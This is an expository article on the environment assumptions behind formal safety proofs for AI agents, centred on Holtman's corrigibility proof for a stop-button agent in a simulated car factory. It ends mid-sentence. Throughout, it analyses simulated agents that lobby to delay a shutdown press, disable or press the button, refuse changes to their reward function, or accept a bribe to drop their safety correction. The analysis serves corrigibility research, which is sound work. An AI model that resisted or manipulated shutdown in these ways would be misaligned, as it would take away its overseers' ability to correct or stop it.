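# Hostile and Unstoppable Environments in Safety Proofs for AI Agents

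## What a proof about an agent assumes about its world

A safety proof for an artificial agent is a mathematical argument that the agent has some desirable property, such as letting its operators switch it off. Each proof holds only for environments that meet certain conditions, so anyone who wants to rely on it has to judge the conditions as well as the mathematics. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) proves that a certain safety layer stops an agent from resisting correction, but only in "non-hostile universes". A hostile environment, in this usage, contains forces that can break the property the proof is about, whether or not anything intends harm. A storm that takes down a power line is enough to make an environment hostile, and it counts as an unstoppable process if no action open to the agent could have prevented the damage.

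Stating such conditions exactly requires a model of how an agent and its world interact. Most researchers in this area take their model from reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn from rewards.

### The loop, and what a policy is worth

At each time step, the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing its next action based on the history, and it may involve chance. The environment is a rule that sets the probabilities of the next observation and reward, given the history and the latest action. It represents everything that determines what happens after the agent acts, including physics, people and other programs.

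The environment's rule takes the whole history as input, so the model allows very odd worlds. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give the example of a world that gives a reward of 1 only when the agent's latest action is the word "prime" or "composite" and correctly describes the number of the current time step.

A policy and an environment together determine how likely each possible future is, and so how much reward to expect. The future has no end, so the rewards need weights that shrink fast enough for the sum to stay finite. This is discounting. In the notation of Cohen and colleagues, the value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ after history $h_{<t}$ is

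$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\left[\,\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k \;\middle|\; h_{<t}\right], \qquad \Gamma_t=\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k .$$

Here $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$, $\gamma_k$ is its weight, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the probability-weighted average over all futures. Dividing by $\Gamma_t$, the total weight of the remaining rewards, keeps the value between 0 and 1 at every step. The usual choice is geometric discounting, $\gamma_k=\gamma^k$ for some $\gamma$ below 1. Regret is how much less value an agent gets than a reference policy, such as the best policy for that environment.

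The discount is also an implicit assumption. With $\gamma = 0.9$, all steps more than 44 ahead together carry less than one per cent of the total weight, so a theorem about value at that discount guarantees almost nothing about what happens 100 steps from now.

### The form of a conditional proof

Each theorem has the same basic form: for every environment $e$ in a class $E$, the agent has property $P$. Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2018) use this form in *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions*, which studies how to construct agent strategies that provably reach a goal. They define an assumption about the world as a set of strategies that the environment might follow, and the agent's strategy must reach the goal against each of them. They also require that the set not be empty. Otherwise the theorem would be true but worthless, since every strategy reaches every goal against an empty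 set. A theorem is hardly more useful if its class contains some environments but none that resembles the place where people will run the agent.

Outside $E$ the theorem leaves everything open. The agent may still have the property there, or it may not.

A larger $E$ makes a proof cover more environments, but it can also leave fewer policies that satisfy $P$. The agent does not know which member of $E$ it is in, so a single policy has to satisfy $P$ in all of them. If no policy does, $P$ has to be weakened.

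For learning agents, the optimality that can be proved depends on which environments are allowed. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, built an agent that eventually acts optimally at every step, for any finite class of environments without randomness. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, proved that for any computable discount schedule, no policy can do this for the class of all non-random environments that a computer could simulate. To see why, suppose a policy becomes optimal in a world where the action "up" always pays 1/2 and "down" pays nothing. At some point it must stop making long runs of "down". A second world is identical until the policy plays "down" for long enough, after which "down" pays 1 forever. The policy never makes a long enough run to discover this, so from any late point on it collects at most 1/2,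 where at least 3/4 was available.

So Lattimore and Hutter weakened the property to require optimality only on average, with lapses that become rarer over time. Under geometric discounting, a policy with this weaker property exists, but it is not computable. Under the more far-sighted schedule $\gamma_k = 1/(k(k+1))$, no policy has even the weaker property.

Proofs that cover a larger class of environments strongly tend to guarantee less, but not always. Lattimore and Hutter define a policy as a fixed function from histories to actions, which excludes random choice. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent called Inq that explores at random, with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. Under geometric discounting, Inq becomes optimal in the limit in every computable environment, a guarantee that fixed policies lose when the class is this large.

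One can also weaken $P$ until some policy always satisfies it. *Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis* (2023) defines a best-effort strategy as one that does not needlessly prevent the agent from reaching its goal, meaning that no other strategy does at least as well in every environment of the class and better in at least one. Such strategies always exist, and they guarantee the goal whenever any strategy can, but otherwise they may achieve very little.

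### Two ways for a guarantee to be impossible

Suppose a robot must keep a lamp lit. It earns a reward of 1 for each step the lamp is lit and 0 for each step it isn't, and the property to prove is that the lamp is always lit.

In the first world the power fails for good at step 3, whatever the robot does. Every policy that keeps the lamp lit until then earns 1, 1, 0, 0 and so on, which at $\gamma=0.9$ has a value of 0.19, and no policy earns more. If $E$ contains this world, the theorem is false for every robot, however well designed. One repair is to remove the world from $E$, and another is to promise low regret instead of light. The second repair works because the robot's regret here is zero, but the theorem then counts the robot as successful even though the lamp is dark from step 3 on.

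The next example uses two worlds, L and R. In both, the robot faces two switches that look exactly alike. One permanently connects the lamp and the other destroys it. If the robot presses neither, the lamp stays dark. The left switch destroys the lamp in world L, and the right switch destroys it in world R.

| What the robot does at step 1 | Value in L | Value in R | Guaranteed in both |
|---|---|---|---|
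| Presses left | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Presses right | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Presses neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tosses a fair coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Each of these two worlds has a policy that always succeeds in it, but no policy is sure to succeed in both. A robot that presses left with probability $p$ and right otherwise gets $1-p$ in L and $p$ in R. The smaller of these is at most 1/2, so a fair coin gives the best worst-case result. Pressing neither does not count as a best effort, but pressing left and pressing right both do, even though each is certain to fail in one of the worlds.

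The obstacle in this pair is that the robot doesn't know which switch is the dud and can't recover from pressing it. If someone fitted a new lamp every morning while the dud switch stayed the same, the robot would need at most one dark day to learn which switch to avoid. Without replacements, it can learn the difference only by pressing a switch, and if that switch is the dud, the lamp is destroyed. A situation like this, in which the agent permanently loses access to a level of reward it could once have reached, is a trap. Under standard definitions of optimality in the limit, as Lattimore and Hutter point out, an agent that enters a "hell" it cannot leave counts as optimal from then on, since no agent could do better from there.

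In the last world, no mistake is permanent, because every morning brings a new lamp and two new switches. Fix one program, and let each day's dud be the switch that this program would press given everything that has happened so far. A robot running the program sits in the dark every day, however cleverly it changes its choice after each failure, because the dud changes too. A robot running a program that always presses the switch the first program wouldn't has light every day. Lattimore and Hutter used this construction to show that every computable policy has a computable environment in which it gets no reward while another policy gets full reward. If $E$ contains such a world for each computable program, no computable program succeeds throughout $E$, although each world is easy on its own.

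In symbols, the power cut is a case of "there is an $e$ in $E$ such that every policy fails". The pair of switches and the made-to-measure dud are cases of "for every policy there is an $e$ in $E$ in which it fails", with no single $e$ that defeats them all. For some classes, the two statements are equivalent. Aminof and colleagues consider classes that contain every environment strategy that enforces a given condition on the course of events. They use a classical theorem about infinite games to show that if no agent strategy succeeds throughout such a class, then a single environment in the class defeats all agent strategies.

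The switches show why. In a third world, neither switch is a dud until the robot touches one, and the switch it touches then destroys the lamp. No agent can succeed in this world. But any single run of it looks like a run of L or R, so a condition that refers only to what happens in a run cannot allow L and R while excluding the third world. To exclude it, a proof must assume something about the world's underlying mechanism, for example that which switch is the dud was fixed beforehand.

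### Whether the true world is among the agent's hypotheses

So far $E$ has been the theorem-writer's list of environments. A learning agent also has its own list, the environments it considers possible. A Bayesian agent gives each of these a starting weight, its prior, and updates the weights as evidence comes in. Proofs about such agents commonly assume that the real environment is on the agent's list, an assumption called realizability or grain of truth. Papers usually state it in a single line. *Exploration Potential* (Leike, 2016), for example, posits a countable class of environments "containing the true environment".

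In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) rely on the classical result that, given a grain of truth, a Bayesian agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities, even in a world that keeps changing and never returns to an earlier state. But good predictions do not guarantee good behaviour. In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) note that where one wrong action can permanently reduce future reward, a Bayesian agent may avoid an action forever because of a mistaken prior, and so never discover the mistake.

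An agent's hypotheses may not include the truth. Suppose the dud switch alternates, left one day and right the next, while the robot only considers hypotheses of the form "each day, independently, the left switch is the dud with probability $q$". With enough data, it settles on $q = 1/2$, the best fit available, and concludes that both switches are equally good. If it then always presses left, for instance, it has light about half the time, whereas a robot that recognised the alternation could have light every day. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem formally: an agent's models are misspecified if, for some action, even the best of them has a strictly positive Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. This divergence measures how much worse a model predicts the data than the true probabilities do. For the robot it is $\ln 2$ per day, and more data does not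 reduce it. The paper also stresses that the agent finds its best-fitting model using data that its own actions generate, so a bad habit can produce evidence that supports it.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, regard realizability as implausible for any agent operating in the real world, and test an alternative. Their agent can hold a set of possibilities without assigning them probabilities, and it picks the policy with the best worst case over the set. Such an agent would toss a coin if it faced L and R and were allowed one. The implementation is a proof of concept for small decision problems with finitely many outcomes. The worst-case figure is guaranteed only if the real world is no worse for the agent than the worst member of the set.

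Lengthening the list is hard when the world contains other agents. Leike and colleagues illustrate this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If each player believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until betrayed, and defect from then on, the best response is a policy of the same type, so each player's policy is on the other's list. If the list also includes the strategy of copying the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer on it. An agent that reasons over a class of opponents is usually more complex than any opponent in the class.

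### Agents outside their world and agents inside it

The extreme case is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent that considers every computable environment possible and gives simpler ones more weight. AIXI is not computable, so its hypotheses do not include a world that contains an AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but never supposes that the game could alter the player. The loop of action, observation and reward has the same assumption built in, that nothing in the environment can overwrite the policy.

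Real machines are part of their environment, made of the same material and smaller than the whole. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call such agents embedded. An embedded agent cannot store an exact model of its world, because the world includes the agent along with everything else. The true environment is therefore ordinarily not among the agent's hypotheses, and guarantees that assume it is (the "grain of truth" condition) do not apply.

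Several repairs exist, but none is complete. Wyeth and Hutter examined the most direct one, an AIXI that predicts its own actions and observations with one joint model. They proved that for some sequences of actions, this model fails to learn even a world that echoes each action back. It is unknown whether the agent would ever choose such a sequence, and a modified version of the model does learn environments without randomness. Leike and colleagues develop a more thorough repair, which gives the agents and their hypotheses access to a "reflective oracle", an idealised device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. These agents' hypotheses can include each other and themselves. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of the approach but say its main limitation is that it still describes an agent with unlimited computing power.

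An agent embedded in its world can sometimes be treated as if it stood outside it. In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) model the agent as a small automaton running inside a much larger computation. They prove that it behaves like a policy acting on an ordinary, partly hidden environment as long as its surroundings affect its internal state only through its inputs. A lamp robot in a sealed case with one camera may meet that condition. If a voltage spike from a failing power line changes a value in its memory, the robot no longer meets the condition, and a theorem about the policy it was supposed to run does not apply to it.

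## A stop-button proof and its three constraints

Holtman posted the first version of the corrigibility proof in 2019 and a revised version in 2020. The agent in the proof is only partly embedded in its environment. Its reward function is part of the environment and can be altered by physical events, but its planning machinery is outside the environment and cannot break. The agent also knows the true probability of everything that could follow from each of its actions, so the truth cannot be missing from its hypotheses.

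### The car factory

The agent in Holtman's running example manages a factory that can build either ten petrol cars or ten electric cars in each time step. The people around it prefer petrol cars at first. After some deliberation they change their minds, and at the end of step 6 they press a button to stop petrol production. Each petrol car earns the agent a reward of 2 before they press the button and −2 afterwards, while each electric car always earns 1. Pressing the button therefore cuts the agent's maximum reward per step from 20 to 10.

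The agent can also lobby to move the button press earlier or later. In a lobbying step, it builds nine petrol cars instead of ten and shifts the press by a number of steps that Holtman calls the agent's lobbying power. Holtman wrote a simulator that computes the reward-maximising behaviour over a factory lifetime of 25 steps, with a discount factor of 0.9. With no lobbying power, the agent built petrol cars for six steps and then switched to electric ones. With a power of 0.1, it lobbied once, in step 6, which was enough to delay the button press by a whole step. With a power of 1.5 or more, the button was never pressed during the factory's lifetime.

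None of these agents disobeyed the button. Each switched to electric cars as soon as the button was pressed, but it had given up cars to delay the press.

One could try to remove the agent's motive to lobby by adjusting the rewards. If an electric car earns exactly 2 after the press, the agent's income stays the same and it stops lobbying. At 1.5 it still lobbied for a later press, and at 2.5 for an earlier one. The designers would therefore have to find the exact balance before they started the agent, because if people chose the figure at the time of the press, the agent would have a reason to lobby them over it. Holtman credits Stuart Armstrong with the solution of programming the agent to calculate the balancing amount itself when the press comes.

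### Six requirements

A corrigible agent does not resist attempts by authorised people to stop it or change its goals. To make this precise for an agent with a shutdown button, *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) listed five requirements. Holtman added a sixth, the last one below.

1. After a press, the agent shuts down.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
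4. It builds sub-agents and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.
6. It maintains the sensors and actuators that it will need for a minimally successful shutdown.

In the factory, "shutting down" means giving up petrol cars.

Soares and colleagues meant Requirement 3 for an agent that profits from shutdown but cannot reach the button. Such an agent might do damage on purpose so that its programmers press it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops this requirement, on the ground that an agent might do well to encourage shutdown when its own actions would lead to catastrophe. The paper's remaining requirement is that the agent does not try to prevent shutdown requests "in circumstances *C*", which moves part of the condition on the environment from the theorem's assumptions into the property to be proved.

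### Compensation for the press

Holtman writes a state of the world as a pair $rx$, where $r$ is the reward function stored in the agent's computer and $x$ is everything else. The state one step later is $sy$. Let $R_N$ be the reward function for normal running and $R_S$ the one that applies after the press. The agent's full reward function $R$ joins them:

$$R(rx,sy)=\begin{cases}R'_N(rx,sy) & \text{before the press}\\ R_S(rx,sy)+f(rx) & \text{at the press}\\ R_S(rx,sy) & \text{after the press}\end{cases}\qquad R'_N=R_N+g$$

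The letters $f$ and $g$ are slots for corrections. With zero in both, this is the agent that lobbies. Holtman fills the first slot with

$$f_c(rx)=V(R'_N,\,R'_N x)-V(R_S,\,R_S x).$$

Here $V(r_c, rx)$ is the expected discounted reward from state $rx$ onwards, measured by $r_c$, when the agent in that state acts on $r$. The first term of $f_c$ is the reward that an agent with no stop button would have earned from this point on, and the second is the reward that an agent acting only on $R_S$ can earn from the same point.

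If the factory ran forever, ten petrol cars per step would be worth $20/(1-0.9)=200$ at the moment of the press, and ten electric cars per step would be worth 100. Without a correction, the press halves the agent's future reward. With the correction, the agent receives a one-time reward of $200-100=100$ at the press and then earns another 100 from electric cars, for the same total of 200 as if the button had not been pressed. Lobbying would therefore mean building one fewer car without gaining any reward. In Holtman's simulations, the corrected agent built petrol cars for six steps and then electric ones at every lobbying power shown, up to 5.

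The agent can still predict exactly when the button will be pressed, but this has almost no effect on what it does, so it invests badly. Holtman offered to let it give up one step of petrol production in return for a petrol line that builds 20 cars per step. It accepted even in step 6, right before the press, and never used the new line. It also turned down an upgrade that would have doubled the output of the electric line, although it was about to build electric cars for the rest of its existence. It accepted the upgrade only when the improved line could build 25 electric cars per step, more than enough to beat ten petrol cars under the old rewards.

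Soares and colleagues had already studied a correction based on Armstrong's idea, which compares the normal reward expected *given that the button is not pressed* with the shutdown reward expected *given that it is*. Conditioning on the press can give the agent a reason to control when the button is pressed. Suppose the agent will get 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected reward is 5. If it first builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, then "no press" implies "heads", and the expected reward given no press rises to 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, which Soares and colleagues call managing the news.

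Holtman's correction starts from the actual state of the world when the button is pressed. The bet is already settled by then, so the correction doesn't make up for a loss. In a simulated version of the gamble, the agent could win double output for one step or get nothing, and the arm came free with the bet. An agent with a correction like the older one took the bet even at a 30 per cent chance of winning. Holtman's agent took it only when the odds were even or better, but it then built the arm, which breaks requirement 3.

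### Keeping the electric line alive

An agent that ignores the coming button press will also neglect equipment that it needs only afterwards. Holtman extends the factory example with a physical process that will disable electric-car production at step 10. The agent can stop this process at step 3, but it then builds one fewer car. The uncorrected agent stops the process because it expects to need the electric line. The agent with $f_c$ alone does not, so it builds electric cars for only three steps after the press before the process disables production and the factory stands idle.

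For this Holtman uses the second slot:

$$g_c(rx,sy)=\begin{cases}-10000 & \text{if } V(R_S,R_S x)<\tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The threshold $\tau$ is 5 in the simulations. A working electric line is worth at least 10, its output in a single step, while a dead one is worth nothing. So the agent incurs a huge penalty in any state from which an $R_S$ agent could achieve almost nothing.

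The penalty takes effect through $f_c$, since $g_c$ applies only before the press and the line fails four steps after it. The payment at the press depends on an imagined future in which normal running continues. In that future the line also fails at step 10, and the penalties begin. They would shrink the payment by far more than the price of a car, so the agent stops the process at step 3. The penalty does not depend on when the press comes, so it gives the agent no reason to lobby.

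### A reward function that the world can reach

Many models of agents keep the reward function outside the world, where nothing can change it. Holtman calls such a function "Platonic". Soares and colleagues used a model of this kind and proved that their agent would give up its ability to shut down in exchange for any gain in normal reward, however small. In their example, an agent that writes control software for heavy machinery would spend no effort on making the machines stop when someone presses the button.

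Holtman attributes part of this failure to the model. If the reward function, including its stop clause, is outside the modeled world, nothing in that world can corrupt it, so an optimal agent has no reason to use resources protecting it. A proof in such a model therefore assumes, without stating it, that the clause will still be there when someone presses the button.

With the function inside the world, the agent chooses actions by

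$$\pi^*(rx)=\underset{a}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \sum_{sy}p(rx,a,sy)\,\big(r(rx,sy)+\gamma V(r,sy)\big),$$

where $p(rx,a,sy)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $rx$ to $sy$. The agent rates every future by the function $r$ that it has now, including futures in which it has come to act on a different function $s$. Such a successor would usually score worse by the present standard, so the agent has a reason to avoid becoming it.

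The simulations support this. Holtman gave the agent an action that rewrites the reward for making electric cars before the stop button is pressed. The agent was indifferent to new values of 0.5 or 1.5, because petrol cars would still earn more reward and its behaviour would not change. It refused to set the value to 2 or more. It also refused to change the penalty for making petrol cars after the button is pressed into a reward of 1 or more, which would have undermined the stop clause.

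But moving the function inside the world does not make the agent prefer machinery that can be stopped. Holtman let the agent build a second petrol line, run by a sub-agent, in either a stoppable or an unstoppable version at the same price. With $f_c$ alone, the agent was indifferent between them. It chose the stoppable line only after Holtman added $g_c$.

### The three constraints

The agent's motive to protect its reward function does not guarantee that the function stays intact, because the environment may contain something that destroys it regardless or something that bribes the agent to change it. Holtman's examples are an Unstoppable Weasel that chews the wiring and a Bribal Cat that offers extra cars. To exclude such environments, Holtman first defines a set of actions that are certain to leave the reward function as it is, called $\mathrm{dntu}(x)$ for "do not touch the utility".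 The proof then concerns a slightly modified agent, $\pi_p^*$, which chooses among equally good actions by picking one from this set if it can and settles any remaining ties by a fixed rule.

**C1, reward preservation.** In every state of the world, the agent chooses an action that is certain to leave its reward function unchanged. The same must hold for an agent that has $R'_N$ or $R_S$ in place of $R$, because the correction terms refer to those agents:

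$$\pi_p^*(rx)\in \mathrm{dntu}(x)\quad\text{for all } r\in\{R,R'_N,R_S\}\text{ and all } x.$$

**C2 (impartial rewards)** requires that the value a reward function assigns to a change in the world not depend on which of the three reward functions is in the agent's memory. Formally, $R_X(r_1x,r_1y)=R_X(r_2x,r_2y)$ for any $R_X$, $r_1$ and $r_2$ among the three. For example, a function that counts cars satisfies C2, while one that gives extra reward for having $R_N$ in memory does not.

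**C3, blind physics.** Nothing in the world reacts to which of the three functions the agent has:

$$p(Rx,a,Ry)=p(R'_Nx,a,R'_Ny)=p(R_Sx,a,R_Sy).$$

C3 allows the world to react to what the agent does, but not to the contents of its memory. "Physics" includes people here, so C3 is false if an inspector reads the agent's memory and treats the agent differently depending on what is there. Holtman concedes that C3 cannot be met perfectly in the physical world but thinks shielding could come very close. An agent may also have a motive to violate C3, and Holtman has an improved design that does not need this constraint.

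The proof also relies on a few unnumbered assumptions. The functions that report the button's state and count the cars must work correctly, and Holtman explicitly leaves aside deception of the sensors. Nothing may alter the discount factor. Holtman thinks the results still hold for an agent that learns if its estimates of the world are consistent enough at each moment to satisfy C2.

### The proof at the moment of the press

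The claim is that once the press has happened, the agent with the combined function $R$ takes exactly the same action as an agent with nothing but $R_S$. In symbols, $\pi_p^*(Rx)=\pi_p^*(R_Sx)$. At the press, the first agent picks the action $a$ that maximises

$$\sum_{sy}p(Rx,a,sy)\,\big(R(Rx,sy)+\gamma V(R,sy)\big).$$

The proof turns this expression into the one that the second agent maximises.

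*Use of C1.* The sum runs over all possible next states, including those in which the agent has lost $R$. By C1, the action it really chooses never leads to such a state, so Holtman deletes those terms:

$$\sum_{y}p(Rx,a,Ry)\,\big(R(Rx,Ry)+\gamma V(R,Ry)\big).$$

This step needs a small repair. Actions that would destroy the reward function are still allowed, and their value is zero because the shortened sum includes none of their outcomes. That would be the highest value if every other action had a negative one, for instance because a second petrol line kept running after the button press. Limiting the choice to actions in $\mathrm{dntu}(x)$ from here on fixes this. C1 already guarantees that the real choice lies in this set, and the set is the same for all three agents.

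*Use of the definition of $R$.* At the press, the reward is $R_S$ plus the correction. From the next step on, $R$ is identical to $R_S$, so the future value $V(R,Ry)$ equals $V(R_S,R_Sy)$. Holtman proves this equality separately by writing out the whole future and replacing one function with the other throughout, which takes all three constraints. The expression becomes

$$\sum_{y}p(Rx,a,Ry)\,\big(R_S(Rx,Ry)+f_c(Rx)+\gamma V(R_S,R_Sy)\big).$$

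The correction $f_c(Rx)$ can be removed because it depends only on the state when the button is pressed, which the present action can no longer change. It therefore adds the same amount to every option and cannot affect which one is best.

*Use of C2 and C3.* C3 allows the replacement of $p(Rx,a,Ry)$ by $p(R_Sx,a,R_Sy)$, and C2 allows the replacement of $R_S(Rx,Ry)$ by $R_S(R_Sx,R_Sy)$. The result is

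$$\sum_{y}p(R_Sx,a,R_Sy)\,\big(R_S(R_Sx,R_Sy)+\gamma V(R_S,R_Sy)\big),$$

which is what the $R_S$ agent maximises. Both agents break ties by the same rule, so they choose the same action.

The correction doesn't affect which action the agent chooses at the press, but it still adds to the value of reaching that point. That value is $V(R_S,R_Sx)+f_c(Rx)$, which equals $V(R'_N,R'_Nx)$. Holtman uses this to prove that before the press the agent behaves exactly like an agent with $R'_N$ alone. In any future, either the button is never pressed and the rewards are those of $R'_N$ throughout, or it is pressed and the value at that point equals what an $R'_N$ agent would have gone on to earn. The two agents therefore agree on the value of every option. An $R'_N$ agent in the factory gains nothing by lobbying, so the corrigible agent doesn't either.

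### Which requirements the proof covers

Only two of the six requirements have a proof of this kind behind them.

| Requirement | What supports it | What it needs from the design or the environment |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Shuts down after a press | Proof | C1, C2, C3 |
| 2. Does not prevent the press | Simulation and argument | Disabling the button costs resources; $R_N$ contains no motive to do so |
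| 3. Does not cause the press | Simulation and argument | Pressing costs resources; $R_N$ contains no motive to do so |
| 4. Builds only stoppable agents | Simulation and argument, with a partial proof for successors | Stoppable sub-agents are more useful to the agent |
| 5. Otherwise pursues its normal goal | Proof, with an exception for $g_c$ | C1, C2, C3 |
| 6. Keeps its shutdown equipment working | Simulation and argument | Nothing defeats the effort to avoid the $g_c$ penalty |

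The button requirements are the most fragile in practice. Because $f_c$ makes the agent indifferent to whether the button is pressed, a small incentive is enough to change what it does. Holtman let the agent press or disable the button in step 3 and varied how this affected car production in that step. If production fell by one per cent, the agent left the button alone. If production was unchanged, leaving the button alone, pressing it and disabling it were equally good. If production rose by one per cent, the agent either pressed the button or disabled it.

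So the engineers have to make sure that interfering with the button has a downside for the agent. In one of Holtman's designs, a remote centre keeps sending the agent cryptographically signed permission to go on with $R_N$, and people press the button by stopping the messages. To disable this button, the agent would have to break the encryption or steal the key from the centre, and security measures can make both very difficult. The reward function could also penalise any object that enters a safety zone around the agent's computer, though the agent might find loopholes in the definition of the zone. These measures are sensible, but they rely on the assumption that interference will have a downside for the agent in the real world, which C1 to C3 do not include.

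The simulated second line was an easy case for requirement 4 because $R_S$ penalises finished petrol cars. A sub-agent that only builds petrol engines never produces a finished car, so neither $R_S$ nor $g_c$ gives the agent a reason to make it stoppable. Holtman expects advanced agents to prefer stoppable sub-agents anyway, since they can't be sure which sub-goals they will have later. That seems plausible for an agent in an unpredictable world, but it is much weaker than a theorem, and the fully informed agent in the proof has less of this uncertainty than any real agent.

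The proof of requirement 5 covers a slightly different property from the one on the original list. Soares and colleagues had noticed a tension between requirements 4 and 5, because an agent that uses any resources to preserve its ability to shut down no longer purely maximises its normal goal. Holtman resolves this by proving equivalence with $R'_N$, which includes the penalty $g_c$, instead of with $R_N$. Holtman also showed in a 2020 companion paper that an agent can meet all six requirements and still lobby for other reasons.

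### Does C1 assume the conclusion?

C1 is a condition on what the agent chooses, while C2 is a condition on how people write the reward functions and C3 is a condition on the world. Much of the worry about advanced agents is that they might remove their own safeguards, and C1 stipulates that this agent never does. One can fairly object that the proof assumes some of the safety it is supposed to establish.

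Holtman presents C1 as a constraint on the universe, which is defensible. Once the reward functions and the tie-breaking rule are fixed, the agent's choices can be calculated from the probabilities $p$. Every environment then either satisfies C1 or doesn't, so C1 defines an environment class. But checking whether a given environment belongs to that class requires working out what three different ideal planners would do in every state of it, which is very difficult unless the environment is small.

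The objection is stronger in some environments than in others. C1 fails if no available action preserves the reward function, as with the Weasel. This failure is due to the environment, so no agent design could prevent it. C1 also fails if such an action exists but another yields more reward, as with the Cat. Here the agent could preserve the reward function, but the proof excludes the case in which it chooses not to.

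Holtman offers some independent support in a separate proof that the agent has an incentive to protect the $R_S$ part of its reward function. The proof compares two actions that differ only in that one changes $R_S$ in a way that would alter later behaviour. If there is any chance that the stop button will be pressed, the agent prefers the action that leaves $R_S$ alone. This result about motivation goes beyond what C1 stipulates, but it doesn't remove the need for C1. The proof assumes that the constraints hold for the original agent and that their equivalents hold for the altered one, and it covers only the case in which the change brings no other advantage.

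Holtman leaves open whether weaker constraints than C1 to C3 would suffice. Holtman regards C2 and C3 as mostly products of the notation, but says the need for some version of C1 "seems unavoidable". Whether C1 holds in practice would depend partly on how robustly people build the agent and partly on the society around it.

The proof probably does need some version of this constraint. If something scrambles the reward function, a theorem about how the agent acts on that function no longer applies. However, the version in the proof is stronger than necessary. It covers every conceivable state of the world, while the argument uses only states reachable from the present one by some course of action. Holtman also suggests proving a weaker equivalence, in which the two agents act alike until one of them loses its reward function. This would at least guarantee their behavior up to that point, but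 nobody had worked it out when Holtman wrote.

### What later proofs assume

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, also treats the agent's goal as part of the state of the world but solves the problem differently. At each step, the agent chooses an action and whether to accept or reject any update to its goal, with no penalty for rejecting. Under the transformed goal, the agent plans only one step ahead. Its reward for each action is the value expected under the original goal *if the agent rejected updates*, whether or not it does, plus a small bonus for accepting them. Since the agent can reject updates without penalty, giving up value to disable the off-switch is pointless even by the original goal's standards, and the bonus gives the agent a reason to accept updates.

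Hudson's assumptions match Holtman's fairly closely. The original goal must be "basic", meaning that its rewards do not depend on which goal the agent has, which is a broader form of C2. Hudson's Condition 1, much like C3, requires that the agent's goal not affect how the rest of the world develops. Hudson needs this condition to show that the transformation doesn't reduce performance, but not to prove that the agent accepts updates. Hudson suspects that real violations of the condition would favour the transformed agent, because people would cooperate with it more readily.

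Hudson's proof has no counterpart of C1. Its definition of a corrigible goal covers only states in which the agent still has that goal, so the theorem, though still true, no longer applies if an intruder scrambles the goal. The proof does need the physical condition on the button. Hudson notes in a footnote that the transformation does not discourage blocking updates when doing so has no downside for the agent, so disrupting the update channel must have one. For sub-agents, the proof assumes a known list of the actions that would create incorrigible ones, a model Hudson calls stylised.

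Hudson also trained small neural networks in a grid world where the way to the goal crosses a tile that triggers a shutdown 90 per cent of the time. In the two layouts where this tile was live, networks trained with the transformation accepted shutdown in 89 and 92 per cent of 64 runs. None of the four alternatives reached 10 per cent. One alternative could not refuse a shutdown, and in most runs it learned to switch the tile off beforehand. The free option to reject shutdown is meant to remove the reason for doing this, though a grid world is a very easy test.

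In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) considers environments that contain a shutdown action, catastrophic states that still earn positive reward, and an action that permanently replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any normal one. Nayebi proves that no agent that maximises the discounted sum of a single reward can satisfy all five of the original requirements across this class. Holtman's agent is of a different type, since it rates the future by its current reward function and would gain nothing by that standard from inflated rewards. Nayebi's remedy is to split the reward into five parts with strict priorities, so that deference to humans always outweighs the task.

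The resulting guarantees cover the agent as its designers built it. Nayebi proves that no procedure can decide, for every agent an adversary has modified, whether that agent will ever violate corrigibility. Checking for violations within a limited number of steps remains feasible.

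## Unstoppable processes, bribes and threats

Holtman uses two animals, the Unstoppable Weasel and the Bribal Cat, to show how a hostile universe can break C1, the reward-preservation constraint. The weasel makes C1 impossible for the agent to satisfy, while the cat bribes the agent to violate it.

### The Weasel and the Cat

In the universe of the Unstoppable Weasel, a weasel gets into the agent's computer and chews the wiring, which scrambles the reward function. Holtman calls it a distant relative of the weasel that shut down the Large Hadron Collider in 2016. No action the agent can take keeps the weasel out, so $\mathrm{dntu}(x)$, the set of reward-preserving actions, is empty, and no agent can be corrigible in this universe.

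An ordinary weasel is less of a problem. If the agent can keep the weasel out by shutting a door, its motive to protect its reward function is enough to make it do so, as long as the agent would lose less by shutting the door than it would from the damage.

The Bribal Cat appears in the car factory just before step 3. It offers extra petrol cars if the agent replaces $f_c$, the correction that makes it indifferent to the stop button, with zero. The agent is free to refuse, and refusing leaves the reward function intact, so $\mathrm{dntu}(x)$ is not empty. C1 fails if accepting is worth more:

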